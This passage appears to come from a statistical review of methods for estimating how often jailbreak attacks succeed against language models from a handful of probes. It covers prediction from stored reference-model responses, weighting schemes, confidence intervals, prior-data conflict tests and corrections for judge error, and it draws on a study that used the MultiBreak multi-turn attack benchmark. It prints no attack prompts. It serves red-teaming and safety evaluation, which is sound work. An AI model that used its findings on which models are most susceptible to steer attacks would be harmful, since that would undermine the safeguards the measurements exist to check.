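Their results show that weighting reduces the error caused by a poor prediction. With 10 questions per topic, the regression's mean squared error was 10% lower than the direct estimate's on a typical dataset, and the weighted average's was 19% lower. With 50 questions, the regression's error was 52% higher than the direct estimate's, but the weighted average's was still 14% lower.

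*tinyBenchmarks* uses the same kind of weight. Maia Polo and colleagues start from a 1988 result by Song, in which the best weight depends on the bias and variance of each estimate and on their covariance. They treat the direct estimate's bias, the prediction's variance and the covariance as zero, which leaves

w = b² / (σ²/m + b²),

where σ² is the average variance of the reference models' outcomes and b is the typical error of the prediction. To estimate b, they fit item response theory to half of the reference models. They then fit abilities to the other models using half of the questions, and predict the scores on the remaining questions.

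Maia Polo and colleagues square the average absolute error instead of averaging the squared errors. For normally distributed errors, this gives only 64% of the mean squared error. In the running example, it would lower w from 0.38 to 0.28, which gives the prediction too much weight but would raise the typical error only from 0.094 to 0.096.

### Learning the weight by cross-validation

Cross-validation finds the weight without estimating v, tau or c. In the jailbreak study, Helm and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on 50 reference models, which works as follows:

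1. Divide the reference models into five groups of ten.
2. Treat the models in one group as targets. Compute their direct estimates from m probes, and predict their ASRs from the other 40 models.
3. Repeat this for the remaining groups.
4. Choose the w that gives the lowest average error against the known ASRs.

Both estimates come from the same probes, as they will for the real target, so the resulting weight reflects any correlation between their errors. The evaluator has to repeat the procedure for each number of probes, but can do so with the stored responses.

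With the keyword judge, the learned weight on the direct estimate averaged 17% at one probe and 84% at fifty. These weights imply that the DKPS prediction was worth about five extra probes when it used one probe and about ten when it used fifty. The conversions are rough because correlated errors would lower the learned weight at one probe and raise it at fifty, but the prediction was evidently worth far fewer than fifty probes.

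The learned weight is right only for targets that resemble the reference models. Helm and colleagues split the models at random, so a target often had other models from the same provider among its reference models. A weight learned this way will be too high for the prediction if the real target comes from a new provider. In the paper on incomplete results, Helm and colleagues avoided this by holding out all of a developer's models together. They tried 21 weights, presumably in steps of 0.05 from 0 to 1, and picked the one with the lowest error on the other developers' models.

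They also compared the learned weight with inverse-variance weighting, which assumes independent errors. On two collections of benchmarks, the learned weight was at least as accurate at every number of questions. With one question per task, its MAE was 0.126 on one collection and 0.068 on the other. Inverse-variance weighting's MAE was higher by 0.007 and 0.012 respectively, so the difference was proportionally larger on the second collection. Correlated errors may explain part of the difference, and the difficulty of estimating a variance from a single answer may also contribute.

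When there are few reference models, cross-validation can produce an erratic weight. The Beta formula with a cautious tau is probably a better choice then, because the evaluator can raise tau to allow for a target that differs from the reference models.

### The fixed rule w = m/M

The cached-responses paper sets w to m/M, the share of the pool that the evaluator has sent, rather than estimating w. Helm and colleagues argue that this relies on DKPS when the evaluator has sent few probes and on the direct estimate when the evaluator has sent almost the whole pool. They also value it as a default that needs no tuning.

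The rule failed in one of the paper's tests. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark with 437 questions, the rule gives a weight of about 0.15 when an evaluator sends 64 of them. The table shows each estimate's MAE with 64 questions on the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions in full set | w = m/M | Direct estimate | DKPS alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2,047 | 0.03 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
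| Medicine | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Translation | 678 | 0.09 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| MATH | 437 | 0.15 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.061 |

On MATH, the combined estimate's error was more than 1.5 times the direct estimate's. If the two errors were independent and roughly normal, the best weight would have been about 0.76, giving an error of about 0.034. On the other three benchmarks, the rule did no visible harm because DKPS was already more accurate than the direct estimate. But the combined estimate was almost the same as DKPS alone, so the verdicts on 64 answers contributed almost nothing.

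The rule depends on the size of the pool, which hardly affects the accuracy of the direct estimate. Fifty random probes are about as informative about a pool of 26,220 prompts as about a pool of 2,622, yet the rule gives them a weight of 0.0019 in the larger pool and 0.019 in the smaller one. Cross-validation on the jailbreak data gave a weight of 0.84 at fifty probes.

The rule's weight, m/M, equals m/(m + a + b) only if the prediction counts for as much as the M − m unsent probes. In the running example, that is 2,612 probes, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.01 rather than 0.12. The rule gives a combined estimate of 0.449, which the ten judged responses barely affect.

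Helm and colleagues also tried constant weights, and described m/M as close to the best in all settings. But in that comparison, with 16 questions on MATH, the m/M rule had an error of 0.068, higher than the direct estimate (0.065), an equal-weighted average (0.060) and a constant weight of 0.8 (0.057).

There is a related formula in which m/M is correct. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the full score as

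(m/M) × (share correct among the questions sent) + (1 − m/M) × (average predicted chance on the rest).

This adds known outcomes to predicted ones, and the predictions also depend on the verdicts. The DKPS prediction doesn't depend on them, so with w = m/M the verdicts don't affect the estimate for the unsent prompts.

The rule sensibly sets the weight to 0 when there are no probes and to 1 when the evaluator has sent the whole pool. But the optimal weight also does this if v includes the finite-pool correction, which reduces v to zero when no prompts are left to send.

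### Combining three estimates

An evaluator may have several predictions, such as one from DKPS and one from the Rasch model. If all the errors are independent, each estimate's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its mean squared error. If the errors are correlated and S is their covariance matrix, the weights that minimise the mean squared error are the row sums of the inverse of S, divided by their total. For two estimates, this reduces to the formula with c.

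A third estimate helps most if its errors differ from those of the other two. The Rasch model and the direct estimate both depend on the number of successes, so they tend to be wrong together. DKPS uses the wording of the responses, so it can distinguish targets with the same number of successes. Helm and colleagues combined all three estimates on the jailbreak data, with weights chosen by cross-validation. With five probes and the keyword judge, the combined estimate had an MAE of 0.108, compared with 0.125 for the Rasch model alone.

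Three weights are harder to learn than one because estimating S requires three variances and three covariances. If two estimates have nearly identical errors, small changes in the data can also produce large weights of opposite sign. Requiring the weights to be between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, as Helm and colleagues did, prevents this.

Another option is to combine the predictions before the weighting step. In the cached-responses paper, Helm and colleagues added the target's Rasch ability to its eight map coordinates and fitted one regression to all nine. They then averaged the result with the direct estimate, again with weight m/M. With 64 MATH questions, this lowered the error from 0.061 to 0.042, because the regression used verdicts that had counted for little under the fixed weight. The Rasch model alone had a still lower error, 0.031, so the extra coordinate only partly made up for the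 poor weight.

The evaluator can also replace the direct estimate in the average with the difference estimate. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, this would reduce the typical error in the running example from 0.094 to about 0.089.

### An interval that includes tau

The combined estimate needs an interval that accounts for the prediction's error as well as the sampling error. Multiplying the direct estimate's standard error by w captures only how much the combined estimate would vary between draws of ten probes. In the running example, this gives 0.38 × 0.153 = 0.058, and an interval from 0.28 to 0.51. The combined estimate's typical error is 0.094, so if errors are roughly normal, that interval would contain the true rate only about 77% of the time.

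The shortcut is most misleading when w is small. With w = m/M, it would give an interval of 0.449 ± 0.001 after ten probes, although the estimate comes almost entirely from a prediction whose typical error is 0.12.

The Beta distribution accounts for both sources of error. The central 95% of Beta(10.3, 15.9) runs from 0.22 to 0.58, compared with 0.11 to 0.60 for the Wilson interval from the probes alone. The prediction narrows the interval by about a quarter, mostly by raising its lower end. This interval still assumes that tau is known and that the two errors are independent. An evaluator who is unsure of tau can compute the interval for several values and report the widest.

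Fogliato and colleagues used a more robust interval, developed by Armstrong and colleagues in 2022. It takes the form

combined estimate ± (critical value) × w × (standard error of the direct estimate),

with a critical value larger than the usual 1.96 to allow for the prediction's error. If prediction errors were exactly normal, the multiplier would be 1.96/sqrt(w), or about 3.2 in the running example. The robust method also uses the fourth powers of past misses to measure how often unusually large ones occur. In tests on language-model benchmarks, these intervals were on average 20% narrower than intervals from the direct estimate, and most of them had coverage of at least 90%, against a target of 95%.

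Even in theory, that 95% is an average over all targets. A developer who computes intervals for 20 system prompts can expect about 19 to contain the true rate, but the ones that miss will tend to be for the prompts whose rates are furthest from the predictions. If one new prompt makes the model much safer than the others do, its interval is among the most likely to be wrong.

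## How accurate the combined estimate is in tests

The jailbreak study by Helm and colleagues appears to be the only published test of the combined estimate on attack success rates. In that study, the combined estimate was clearly more accurate than the direct estimate at five and ten probes, but only slightly more accurate at fifty. Two other studies with the same first author tested similar combinations on capability benchmarks, which measure whether models can do a task rather than whether they refuse one.

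### Design of the jailbreak study

The 2,622 prompts come from MultiBreak, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. Helm and colleagues sent only the last turn of each attack, so their rates don't measure how well gradual attacks work. They left three of the 82 models out of the prediction test because too many calls had failed. The other 79 range from small open models such as Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

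The prompts include 254 harmless controls, and the full-set ASR counts an answer to a control as a successful attack, so it isn't purely a rate of harmful help. A model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every control would have an ASR of about 0.10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was 0.000, so it can't have answered the controls. Most of its responses were content-filter blocks, which count as refusals. Including the controls doesn't favour any of the estimation methods, because they all estimate the same figure.

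Each trial went as follows:

1. Split the 79 models at random into 50 reference models and 29 targets.
2. Draw m probes at random from the pool, with m set to 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.
3. Compute the direct estimate and the DKPS prediction for every target, and combine them with a weight learned on the reference models.
4. Compare the results with the targets' full-set ASRs.

Helm and colleagues averaged the errors over 200 random splits. They also tested the population mean, the family mean, the Rasch model, and a three-way combination of DKPS, Rasch and the direct estimate. They ran the whole comparison with both the keyword judge and the language model judge, GPT-4o-mini.

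The average at each budget covers 5,800 target estimates from 200 splits. Averaging over the splits removes most of the random variation due to any one split, but the estimates still come from only 79 models.

### Errors in the estimated rate

With the keyword judge, combining DKPS with the direct estimate lowered the MAE by 0.052 at five probes, 0.024 at ten and 0.003 at fifty. The relative size of these gains depends on the direct estimate's own error. For random yes-or-no probes, the binomial distribution limits how large that error can be, so one can calculate the minimum share of it that the combination removed. The error also falls with the square root of the number of probes, so one can estimate how many random probes would have matched the combination's accuracy.

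| Probes | Reduction in MAE | Highest possible MAE of the direct estimate | Share of error removed | Direct probes needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.19 | at least 28% | about 10 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.13 | at least 19% | about 16 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.06 | at least 5% | about 56 |

Using the reference models saved about five or six probes at all three budgets, close to the five to ten extra probes implied by the learned weights. Five extra probes double a budget of five but add little to a budget of fifty.

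Under both judges, the combined estimate had a lower error by the fifth probe than the family mean, which needs no probes. With the keyword judge, its error was lower from the first probe.

The Rasch model had lower errors than DKPS alone from ten probes upward, but DKPS was still useful alongside it. The three-way combination had the lowest error of any method using probes, at every budget and under both judges. With five probes and the keyword judge, its error was 0.108, compared with 0.125 for Rasch alone. An evaluator who already has verdicts on all the reference responses can add the Rasch model without further queries.

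Errors were lower throughout with the language model judge than with the keyword judge, mainly because it recorded fewer successes. Its average success rate was 0.226, compared with 0.513 for the keyword judge. Single outcomes vary less at the lower rate, so every estimate based on them is less noisy.

### How much of the gain comes from the map

Some of the improvement would have occurred without DKPS, because averaging the direct estimate with the population mean also reduces its error. Helm and colleagues reported the population mean only as a separate baseline, not combined with the direct estimate.

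By a rough calculation, if the models' keyword ASRs had a standard deviation of 0.20 around their mean of 0.513, that simpler combination, pulling each direct estimate towards the mean by the best amount, would lower the MAE by about 0.049 at five probes, 0.022 at ten and 0.003 at fifty. These are almost exactly the gains in the study. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the gains would be about 0.032, 0.014 and 0.001. The map could therefore account for anywhere from very little to about half of the total gain in accuracy, depending on how much the models differ.

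The study's tests with fewer axes also suggest that much of the combined estimate's gain comes from averaging. At five probes, the DKPS prediction alone beat the direct estimate by 0.031 with eight axes but by only 0.005 with one, while the combined estimate's advantage fell only from 0.052 to 0.045. A poor map reduced the advantage only slightly because cross-validation could adjust the weight to suit it. The choice of embedding model had even less effect, as the combined estimate's gain at five probes stayed between 0.050 and 0.054 across five different models.

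An evaluator who doesn't want to embed thousands of responses could therefore start by using the Beta formula with a population or family mean. The map would be worth the extra work only if its estimates were more accurate than these.

### Finding the most susceptible models

Helm and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could pick out the most susceptible quarter of models, so that a developer could defend those first. This only requires the estimates to rank the models well, even if the rates are wrong.

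The evaluator ranks the target models by estimated ASR and flags them from the top down. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to the most susceptible quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter flagged so far. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about 0.25, because a quarter of the models belong to the group. Suppose two of eight models belong to it, and the ranking puts them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, and averaging the two gives an area of 0.75.

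With the keyword judge, the combination of DKPS and the direct estimate scored 0.84 at ten probes and 0.94 at fifty, compared with 0.87 at fifty for DKPS alone. At five probes, DKPS alone scored 0.67 and the direct estimate 0.59. With the language model judge, these five-probe scores were nearly the same, at 0.66 and 0.60.

The five-probe comparison is better evidence for the map than the MAE results are. Pulling every direct estimate towards the population mean with the same weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't raise the AUPRC. The map must have added information about individual targets. Part of its advantage probably comes from breaking ties, since five probes allow only six different direct estimates for 29 models.

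A high AUPRC doesn't mean the estimated rates are accurate, however. If every estimate were 0.10 too high, the ranking and the AUPRC would not change. The evaluator in the running example wants the rate for one target, so MAE is the relevant measure. A developer choosing among 20 system prompts might care more about the ranking.

### What "98% fewer probes" means

The study's main result is an AUPRC of 0.94 using 50 of the 2,622 prompts, about 98% fewer probes than a full evaluation. With ten probes, the AUPRC is 0.84 and the reduction is 99.6%.

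Both figures compare the combined estimate with sending the whole pool. A direct estimate from 50 probes also uses 98% fewer probes than the whole pool, and it needs no reference models. Helm and colleagues report that the direct estimate's performance converges to the combined estimate's at large budgets, and at 50 probes its MAE was only 0.003 higher than the combined estimate's. A direct estimate from 50 random probes would therefore probably achieve most of the AUPRC of 0.94.

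With fifty probes, the combined estimate is less accurate than a full evaluation. It could be off by about 0.05 on average, whereas random variation in the responses changes the attack success rate measured on the full set by only about 0.01.

The percentage also leaves out the calls to the reference models. Collecting responses from 50 models to all 2,622 prompts takes 131,100 calls. If an evaluator did this only to save six probes per target, they would have to test about 22,000 targets before the probes saved matched the calls made. The method makes more sense for an organisation that already has the responses from earlier evaluations, or for one whose probes are expensive because humans judge them.

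### One model with 100 system prompts

Helm and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 100 system prompts for Gemma 3 4B, which they picked because its ASR was closest to the median of the 79 models. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the system prompts, which covered six kinds of use, including explicit safety rules, personas, tone instructions and limits on subject matter.

The combined estimate had an AUPRC of 0.62 at five probes, 0.73 at ten and 0.86 at fifty. It beat both DKPS alone and the direct estimate at every number of probes tested. At ten and fifty probes, the scores were lower than in the test on different models. One likely reason is that the system prompts' jailbreak success rates are closer together, which makes them harder to rank from a few noisy outcomes.

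This experiment is the closest to the running example, and it supports using versions of the same model as references. But it covers only one small model, and one language model wrote all the prompts, so many of them may be more alike than prompts written by different developers. A stricter test would leave out one of the six kinds entirely, to simulate a developer adding a type of safeguard that none of the stored versions has.

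### Predicting susceptibility from harmless probes

In the jailbreak study, most maps built from a single category of prompts had lower errors than the family mean, and the most accurate came from prompts for adult content, under both judges. The map from the harmless controls was about as accurate as a typical map from a harmful category.

An independent study makes this result more plausible. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to the results of up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, consists of harmless requests that look harmful. The AI models' scores for answering these requests correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with their scores for refusing harmful requests on two other benchmarks, so models that refuse harmless lookalikes tend to refuse harmful requests too.

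The controls in the jailbreak study are also lookalikes, so neither result implies that ordinary requests, such as a question about cooking, would be equally informative. Each map used at least 70 prompts, so the accuracy of a prediction from five or ten harmless probes is an open question.

### Capability benchmarks with whole families held out

Helm and colleagues' study of cached responses used HELM-Lite (HELM stands for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public set of benchmark results. The data cover up to 95 models from 20 developers on tasks in law, medicine, translation and mathematics. These benchmarks measure capability, so the results show how the method behaves on cached responses but not how accurate it is for jailbreaks.

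Helm and colleagues used a leave-one-family-out test, which is stricter than the jailbreak study's test because it removes all models related to the target from the references. The estimate for a new Llama release, for example, can't use an earlier release's score. They held out each family in turn and repeated the procedure for 1,024 random sets of questions. The table gives the MAEs. The combined estimate uses the fixed weight m/M.

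| Task | Population mean, no questions | Direct, 1 question | Combined, 1 | Direct, 4 | Combined, 4 | Direct, 16 | Combined, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.093 | 0.462 | 0.090 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.051 |
| Medicine | 0.131 | 0.429 | 0.117 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.087 | 0.065 |
| Translation | 0.049 | 0.144 | 0.039 | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Mathematics | 0.234 | 0.353 | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.080 |

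The paper claims that its methods can reach a given accuracy with less than a tenth of the questions. On law, the combined estimate with one question was indeed slightly more accurate than the direct estimate with sixteen, but so was the population mean, which uses no questions. The large gap between the first two MAEs after the population mean is mostly due to how inaccurate a direct estimate from one question is.

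With four questions, the combined estimate's error was 26% to 55% lower than the population mean's and 37% to 65% lower than the direct estimate's, even though no model from the target's family was available. With sixteen questions, it still had a clear advantage on three tasks, but it had none on mathematics because the fixed weight still favoured the DKPS prediction.

Because the direct estimate had so little weight, this was mainly a test of DKPS alone. The responses also differed from those in a jailbreak evaluation. For law and medicine, each response was a choice from a fixed list, so the map was based on which options the models picked rather than how they worded their answers.

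Some random sets of fewer than ten questions produced no improvement or made the estimate worse. On medicine and mathematics, some models benefited much more than others. The choice of embedding model also mattered more than in the jailbreak study. On one group of mathematics questions, the error with a single question was about 0.12 for the best embedding and about 0.15 for the worst, but the difference disappeared by thirty questions.

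### Models that answered different questions

In the study of sparse and unpaired responses, Helm and colleagues gave every model its own random questions. They replaced DKPS with PKPS, which can compare responses to similar questions. They again held out whole families, but learned the weight instead of fixing it at m/M. They tested 93 models on 18 HELM-Lite tasks and 45 models on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, the public collection of incomplete results described earlier. Neither set of tasks measures how often attacks succeed. The table again gives MAEs.

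| Collection | Questions per task | Direct estimate | PKPS alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM-Lite | 1 | 0.292 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| HELM-Lite | 8 | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.073 |
| Every Eval Ever | 1 | 0.224 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Every Eval Ever | 8 | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.050 |

The HELM-Lite result at eight questions is the clearest evidence here for combining two estimates. PKPS alone was less accurate than the direct estimate, but combining the two reduced the direct estimate's error by about a fifth.

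In the one-question results, "one question" means one per task, so the map used 18 responses from each model on HELM-Lite, while the direct estimate for a task used one. The comparison is fair for someone who evaluates a model on many tasks at once, but an evaluator with only one jailbreak probe would have a much poorer map.

The published comparison also omits the population mean as a baseline. Weighting the four subjects in the earlier HELM-Lite test by their number of tasks in this one gives an estimated error of about 0.14 for that baseline. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because averaging by subject partly cancels the errors on separate tasks. So at one question per task on HELM-Lite, PKPS alone was probably little better than the population mean, and the combined estimate's real advantage was far smaller than the drop from 0.292 to 0.126.

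The combined estimate is more accurate on average, but not for every pair of model and task. Across the HELM-Lite experiments, it was closer to the truth than the direct estimate for 69% of pairs, and for 78% with one question per task. For the remaining pairs, using the reference models didn't help or made the estimate worse.

### Related models and independent evidence

The jailbreak study's random splits usually put models closely related to the target among the reference models. Fifty of the 82 models come from five providers, and three of the 82 are releases of GPT-4o. When one of these three was a target, there was about an 87% chance that at least one of the other two was a reference.

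This is realistic for a developer testing a new version of a known model. For the first model from a new company, the published errors are probably too low. The gains in the two benchmark studies persisted without related models, so related models can't fully explain them. But safety training depends partly on company policy, and models from different companies may differ more in what they refuse than in how well they do mathematics. Helm and colleagues could run a leave-one-family-out test on their stored jailbreak responses without querying the models again.

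All three studies also come from overlapping teams. Hayden Helm is the first author of each, and his employer, Helivan, publishes software for the method. No independent team appears to have repeated the jailbreak experiment, and no one can now repeat it exactly because providers have withdrawn some of the model versions.

Two independent studies support the broader idea that a few well-chosen prompts and stored results can replace most of a safety benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their prediction models to results from a random 75% of the language models and predicted full scores for the rest. For several individual benchmarks, about ten prompts were enough when each was chosen based on the previous responses. In their tests of fixed sets, selected prompts gave lower errors than random sets of the same size, even though the random sets were calibrated against stored results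 in the same way.

They also found that the Rasch model is too simple for this kind of data. It assumes that every prompt separates susceptible models from resistant ones equally sharply, but the results contradicted this on all eight benchmarks. A model that estimates sharpness separately for each prompt might improve on the Rasch results in the jailbreak study. A single underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, so results from one safety benchmark may not predict results on another well.

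*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar adaptive method on six safety benchmarks. It measured how well a reduced test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. On every benchmark where the method could reach a rank correlation above 0.90, it did so with at least 80% fewer prompts. As with AUPRC, a good ranking doesn't imply accurate rates. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the prompts, so most of the ranking depended on differences of a few percentage points.

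Both studies split their models at random, so both have the problem of related models, and random splits rarely produce a target outside the range of the reference models. Neither study tested DKPS or its combination with a direct estimate. Bowyer and colleagues didn't test DKPS either, but in their test on stronger models, which used capability benchmarks, a plain average of random questions beat every method except AIPW, both in estimating scores and in ranking the models. The closest equivalent of that test for jailbreaks would use a target with much stronger safeguards than any reference model, and no published test of the combined estimate covers that case.

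## Checking whether the combined estimate can be trusted

The combined estimate is most likely to mislead when the target has much stronger safeguards than the reference models, because the prediction pulls the estimate towards the reference models' rates and makes it too high. The estimate is too low for a target that is unusually easy to jailbreak. Judge errors, outdated reference results and hand-picked probes can also distort it. An evaluator can check for each of these problems, although some checks need more than ten probes.

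### A target unlike the reference models

Suppose the target's true ASR is 0.01, but the reference models predict 0.20 with a typical error of 0.12. As a Beta prior, this prediction is equivalent to about ten extra probes, two of which succeeded. The table shows the combined estimate when every real probe fails.

| Probes, all failed | Chance of this at a true rate of 0.01 | w | Combined estimate | 95% upper bound from the probes alone |
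|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

After ten failures, the combined estimate is ten times the true rate, while the direct estimate of 0 is off by only 0.01. The 95% interval from the Beta distribution runs from about 0.013 to 0.26, so it just misses the true rate. The average error of the combined estimate is

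(1 − w) × (prediction − true rate),

which is about 0.096 for ten probes. More probes reduce this error by raising w, but more reference models of the same kind would leave the prediction at 0.20.

Helm and colleagues' jailbreak study included models with low ASRs, such as GLM-5 at 0.026 and Qwen3.5 9B at 0.035 under the keyword judge. If the prediction for GLM-5 were the population mean of 0.513, the combined estimate from 50 probes, with the average learned weight, would be about 0.84 × 0.026 + 0.16 × 0.513 = 0.10, four times the true rate. DKPS could do better by placing GLM-5 near other models with low rates, but only if the reference set contains some.

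The combined estimate is instead too low for a target that has lost its safeguards, for example through careless fine-tuning. Under the running example's prior, 9 successes in 10 probes give a combined estimate of 0.62. If the true rate is 0.90, this estimate makes an almost defenceless model look only moderately susceptible.

Estimates are especially likely to be misleading for new frontier models and newly defended systems. The reference models are usually older than a new frontier model and may have had different safety training. A developer testing a new safeguard hopes for a success rate lower than any reference model's. Both tau and w depend on how well the method predicted earlier models, none of which had the new safeguard, so the evaluator will give the prediction too much weight.

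Zhang and colleagues concluded from capability benchmarks that prediction "fails just when it is most needed". When Bowyer and colleagues tested stronger models, only AIPW beat random sampling, and its confidence interval overlapped random sampling's on every measure. In the cached-responses paper, Helm and colleagues consider the ceiling on nearest-neighbour predictions a minor limitation, because most practitioners evaluate models behind the frontier or check that a modification hasn't made a model worse. This defence is weaker for jailbreaks, because developers often modify a model to push its ASR below those of earlier versions.

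An evaluator who uses DKPS can check how far the target is from its nearest reference model. If that distance is larger than almost all the nearest-neighbour distances among the reference models, the prediction is an extrapolation. Disagreement between prediction methods is another warning sign. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) combines this disagreement with features of the model and the benchmark to estimate how reliable a predicted score is. For jailbreaks, the evaluator could compare the family mean, DKPS and Rasch predictions, and raise tau if they differ widely. Agreement between them is less informative, because they all use the same reference models and can be wrong together.

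### When the probes contradict the prior

Statisticians use the term prior-data conflict for observations that would be very surprising if the prior were right. In the words of *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019), a prior fails "when the true value lies in its tails". The evaluator doesn't know the true rate but can calculate how likely the observed outcomes were under the prior. For a Beta(a, b) prior, the chance of m failures in a row is

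b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next probe fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. Under the running example's prior, Beta(7.3, 8.9), the first factor is 0.55, the second is 0.58, and the product of the first twenty, which is the probability that all twenty probes fail, is about 0.0007. An evaluator who sees 20 failures should therefore drop this prior and report the direct estimate of 0, with its 95% upper bound of 0.14.

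The same test works for any number of successes. The chance of exactly s successes in m probes is

(number of ways to choose s probes from m) × B(a + s, b + m − s) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, available in most statistical software. The evaluator adds up the chances of the observed result and every result further from the prediction in the same direction. In the running example, the chance of 3 or fewer successes in 10 is 0.32, so there is no sign of conflict.

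The combined estimate does not show when the prior and the probes conflict. After 0 successes in 20 probes, the Beta distribution has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.066. After 9 successes in 20, which would match the prediction exactly, its standard deviation would be 0.082. The estimate from the contradictory result therefore appears more precise, even though its mean lies above the upper bound from the probes alone. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) notes that conjugate priors are insensitive to conflict in this way. A conjugate prior, such as the Beta prior used here, keeps the same mathematical form after updating.

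Evans and Moshonov proposed a widely used version of the test in 2006. It adds up the chances of all results no more likely than the observed one, in either direction. For 0 successes in 20, this gives 0.0014. But the test can miss a well-defended target. After 50 failures under the 0.20 prior, the chance of so few successes is 0.02, but the two-sided figure is still above 0.1 because it includes many unlikely high results. An evaluator worried about overestimating a safe model's ASR should test the lower tail by itself. Testing both tails separately at 5% would reject up to 10% of sound priors.

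The test is weak when there are very few probes, as the chances of an unbroken run of failures show.

| Failures in a row | Chance if the prediction is 0.45 | Chance if the prediction is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 0.09 |
| 50 | less than 0.00001 | 0.02 |

With a 5% cut-off, six failures are enough to contradict the first prior, but contradicting the second takes 30. In the earlier case of the well-defended target, ten failures have a 21% chance under the prior, so the prior passes the test even though the combined estimate is ten times too high. The evaluator can work out in advance how many failures would reveal a conflict, and passing the test with fewer probes than that is little evidence for the prior.

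The calculation also assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the target's responses. A DKPS prediction does depend on them, so it is correlated with the direct estimate, and this correlation can hide a conflict between the two. Testing the population or family mean instead avoids this problem.

The evaluator can weaken a contradicted prior instead of dropping it. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) does this by making the prior count as fewer observations. If the running example's prior keeps its mean of 0.45 but counts as two probes instead of 16, the chance of 20 failures is 0.07 and the combined estimate is 0.04. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes preparing a series of weaker priors before seeing the data and moving along it until the conflict disappears. Preparing the series in advance prevents the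 evaluator from choosing a prior because of the answer it gives.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

All the estimates so far are of the share of responses that the judge labels as successes. To estimate how often the attacks really succeed, the evaluator needs the judge's two error-related rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If the real success rate is θ, the average observed rate r is

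r = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper:

θ = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With an observed rate of 0.30, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the corrected rate is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the switch happens at a real rate of 0.5. A well-defended target with a real rate of 0.01 would have an observed rate of 0.108 on average, and more than 90% of its recorded successes would be false. Sending more probes wouldn't remove this error. If the same judge scored the reference models, the prior-based estimate would contain similar errors, so it could agree with the direct estimate even though both were wrong.

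The correction makes the estimate noisier because it divides the standard error by TPR − FPR. In the running example, the direct estimate's standard error rises from 0.145 to 0.181. Its variance increases by 56%, so ten probes provide about as much information as 6.4 with a perfect judge. If TPR − FPR were 0.4, the variance would be more than six times the uncorrected variance. The corrected rate can also be negative when few probes succeed, in which case the evaluator should replace it with 0.

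The TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues account for this with the variance formula

[r(1 − r)/m + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m_0 + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m_1] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where m_0 and m_1 are the numbers of real failures and real successes among the labelled responses. With 50 of each, the standard error for ten probes is 0.186, barely above 0.181. For the full pool of 2,622 prompts it would still be 0.043, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the judge, so at that point more labels would help and more probes would not.

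If the same rates apply to the target and the reference models, the evaluator can correct the combined estimate directly. In the running example, the correction lowers the estimate from 0.39 to 0.37 and raises its typical error from 0.094 to about 0.12.

However, judges are often less reliable on some models than on others. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a real ASR of 0.50 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the average observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. Correcting the first model's rate with the second model's TPR and FPR would give 0.27 instead of the real 0.50. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a report that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a successful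 attack, but rarely made this error on other models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured such differences on MMLU-Pro questions. When one judge graded biology answers, TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result with the wrong sign. In some of Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction was worse than none. The evaluator should therefore measure the judge's error rates on the target's own responses.

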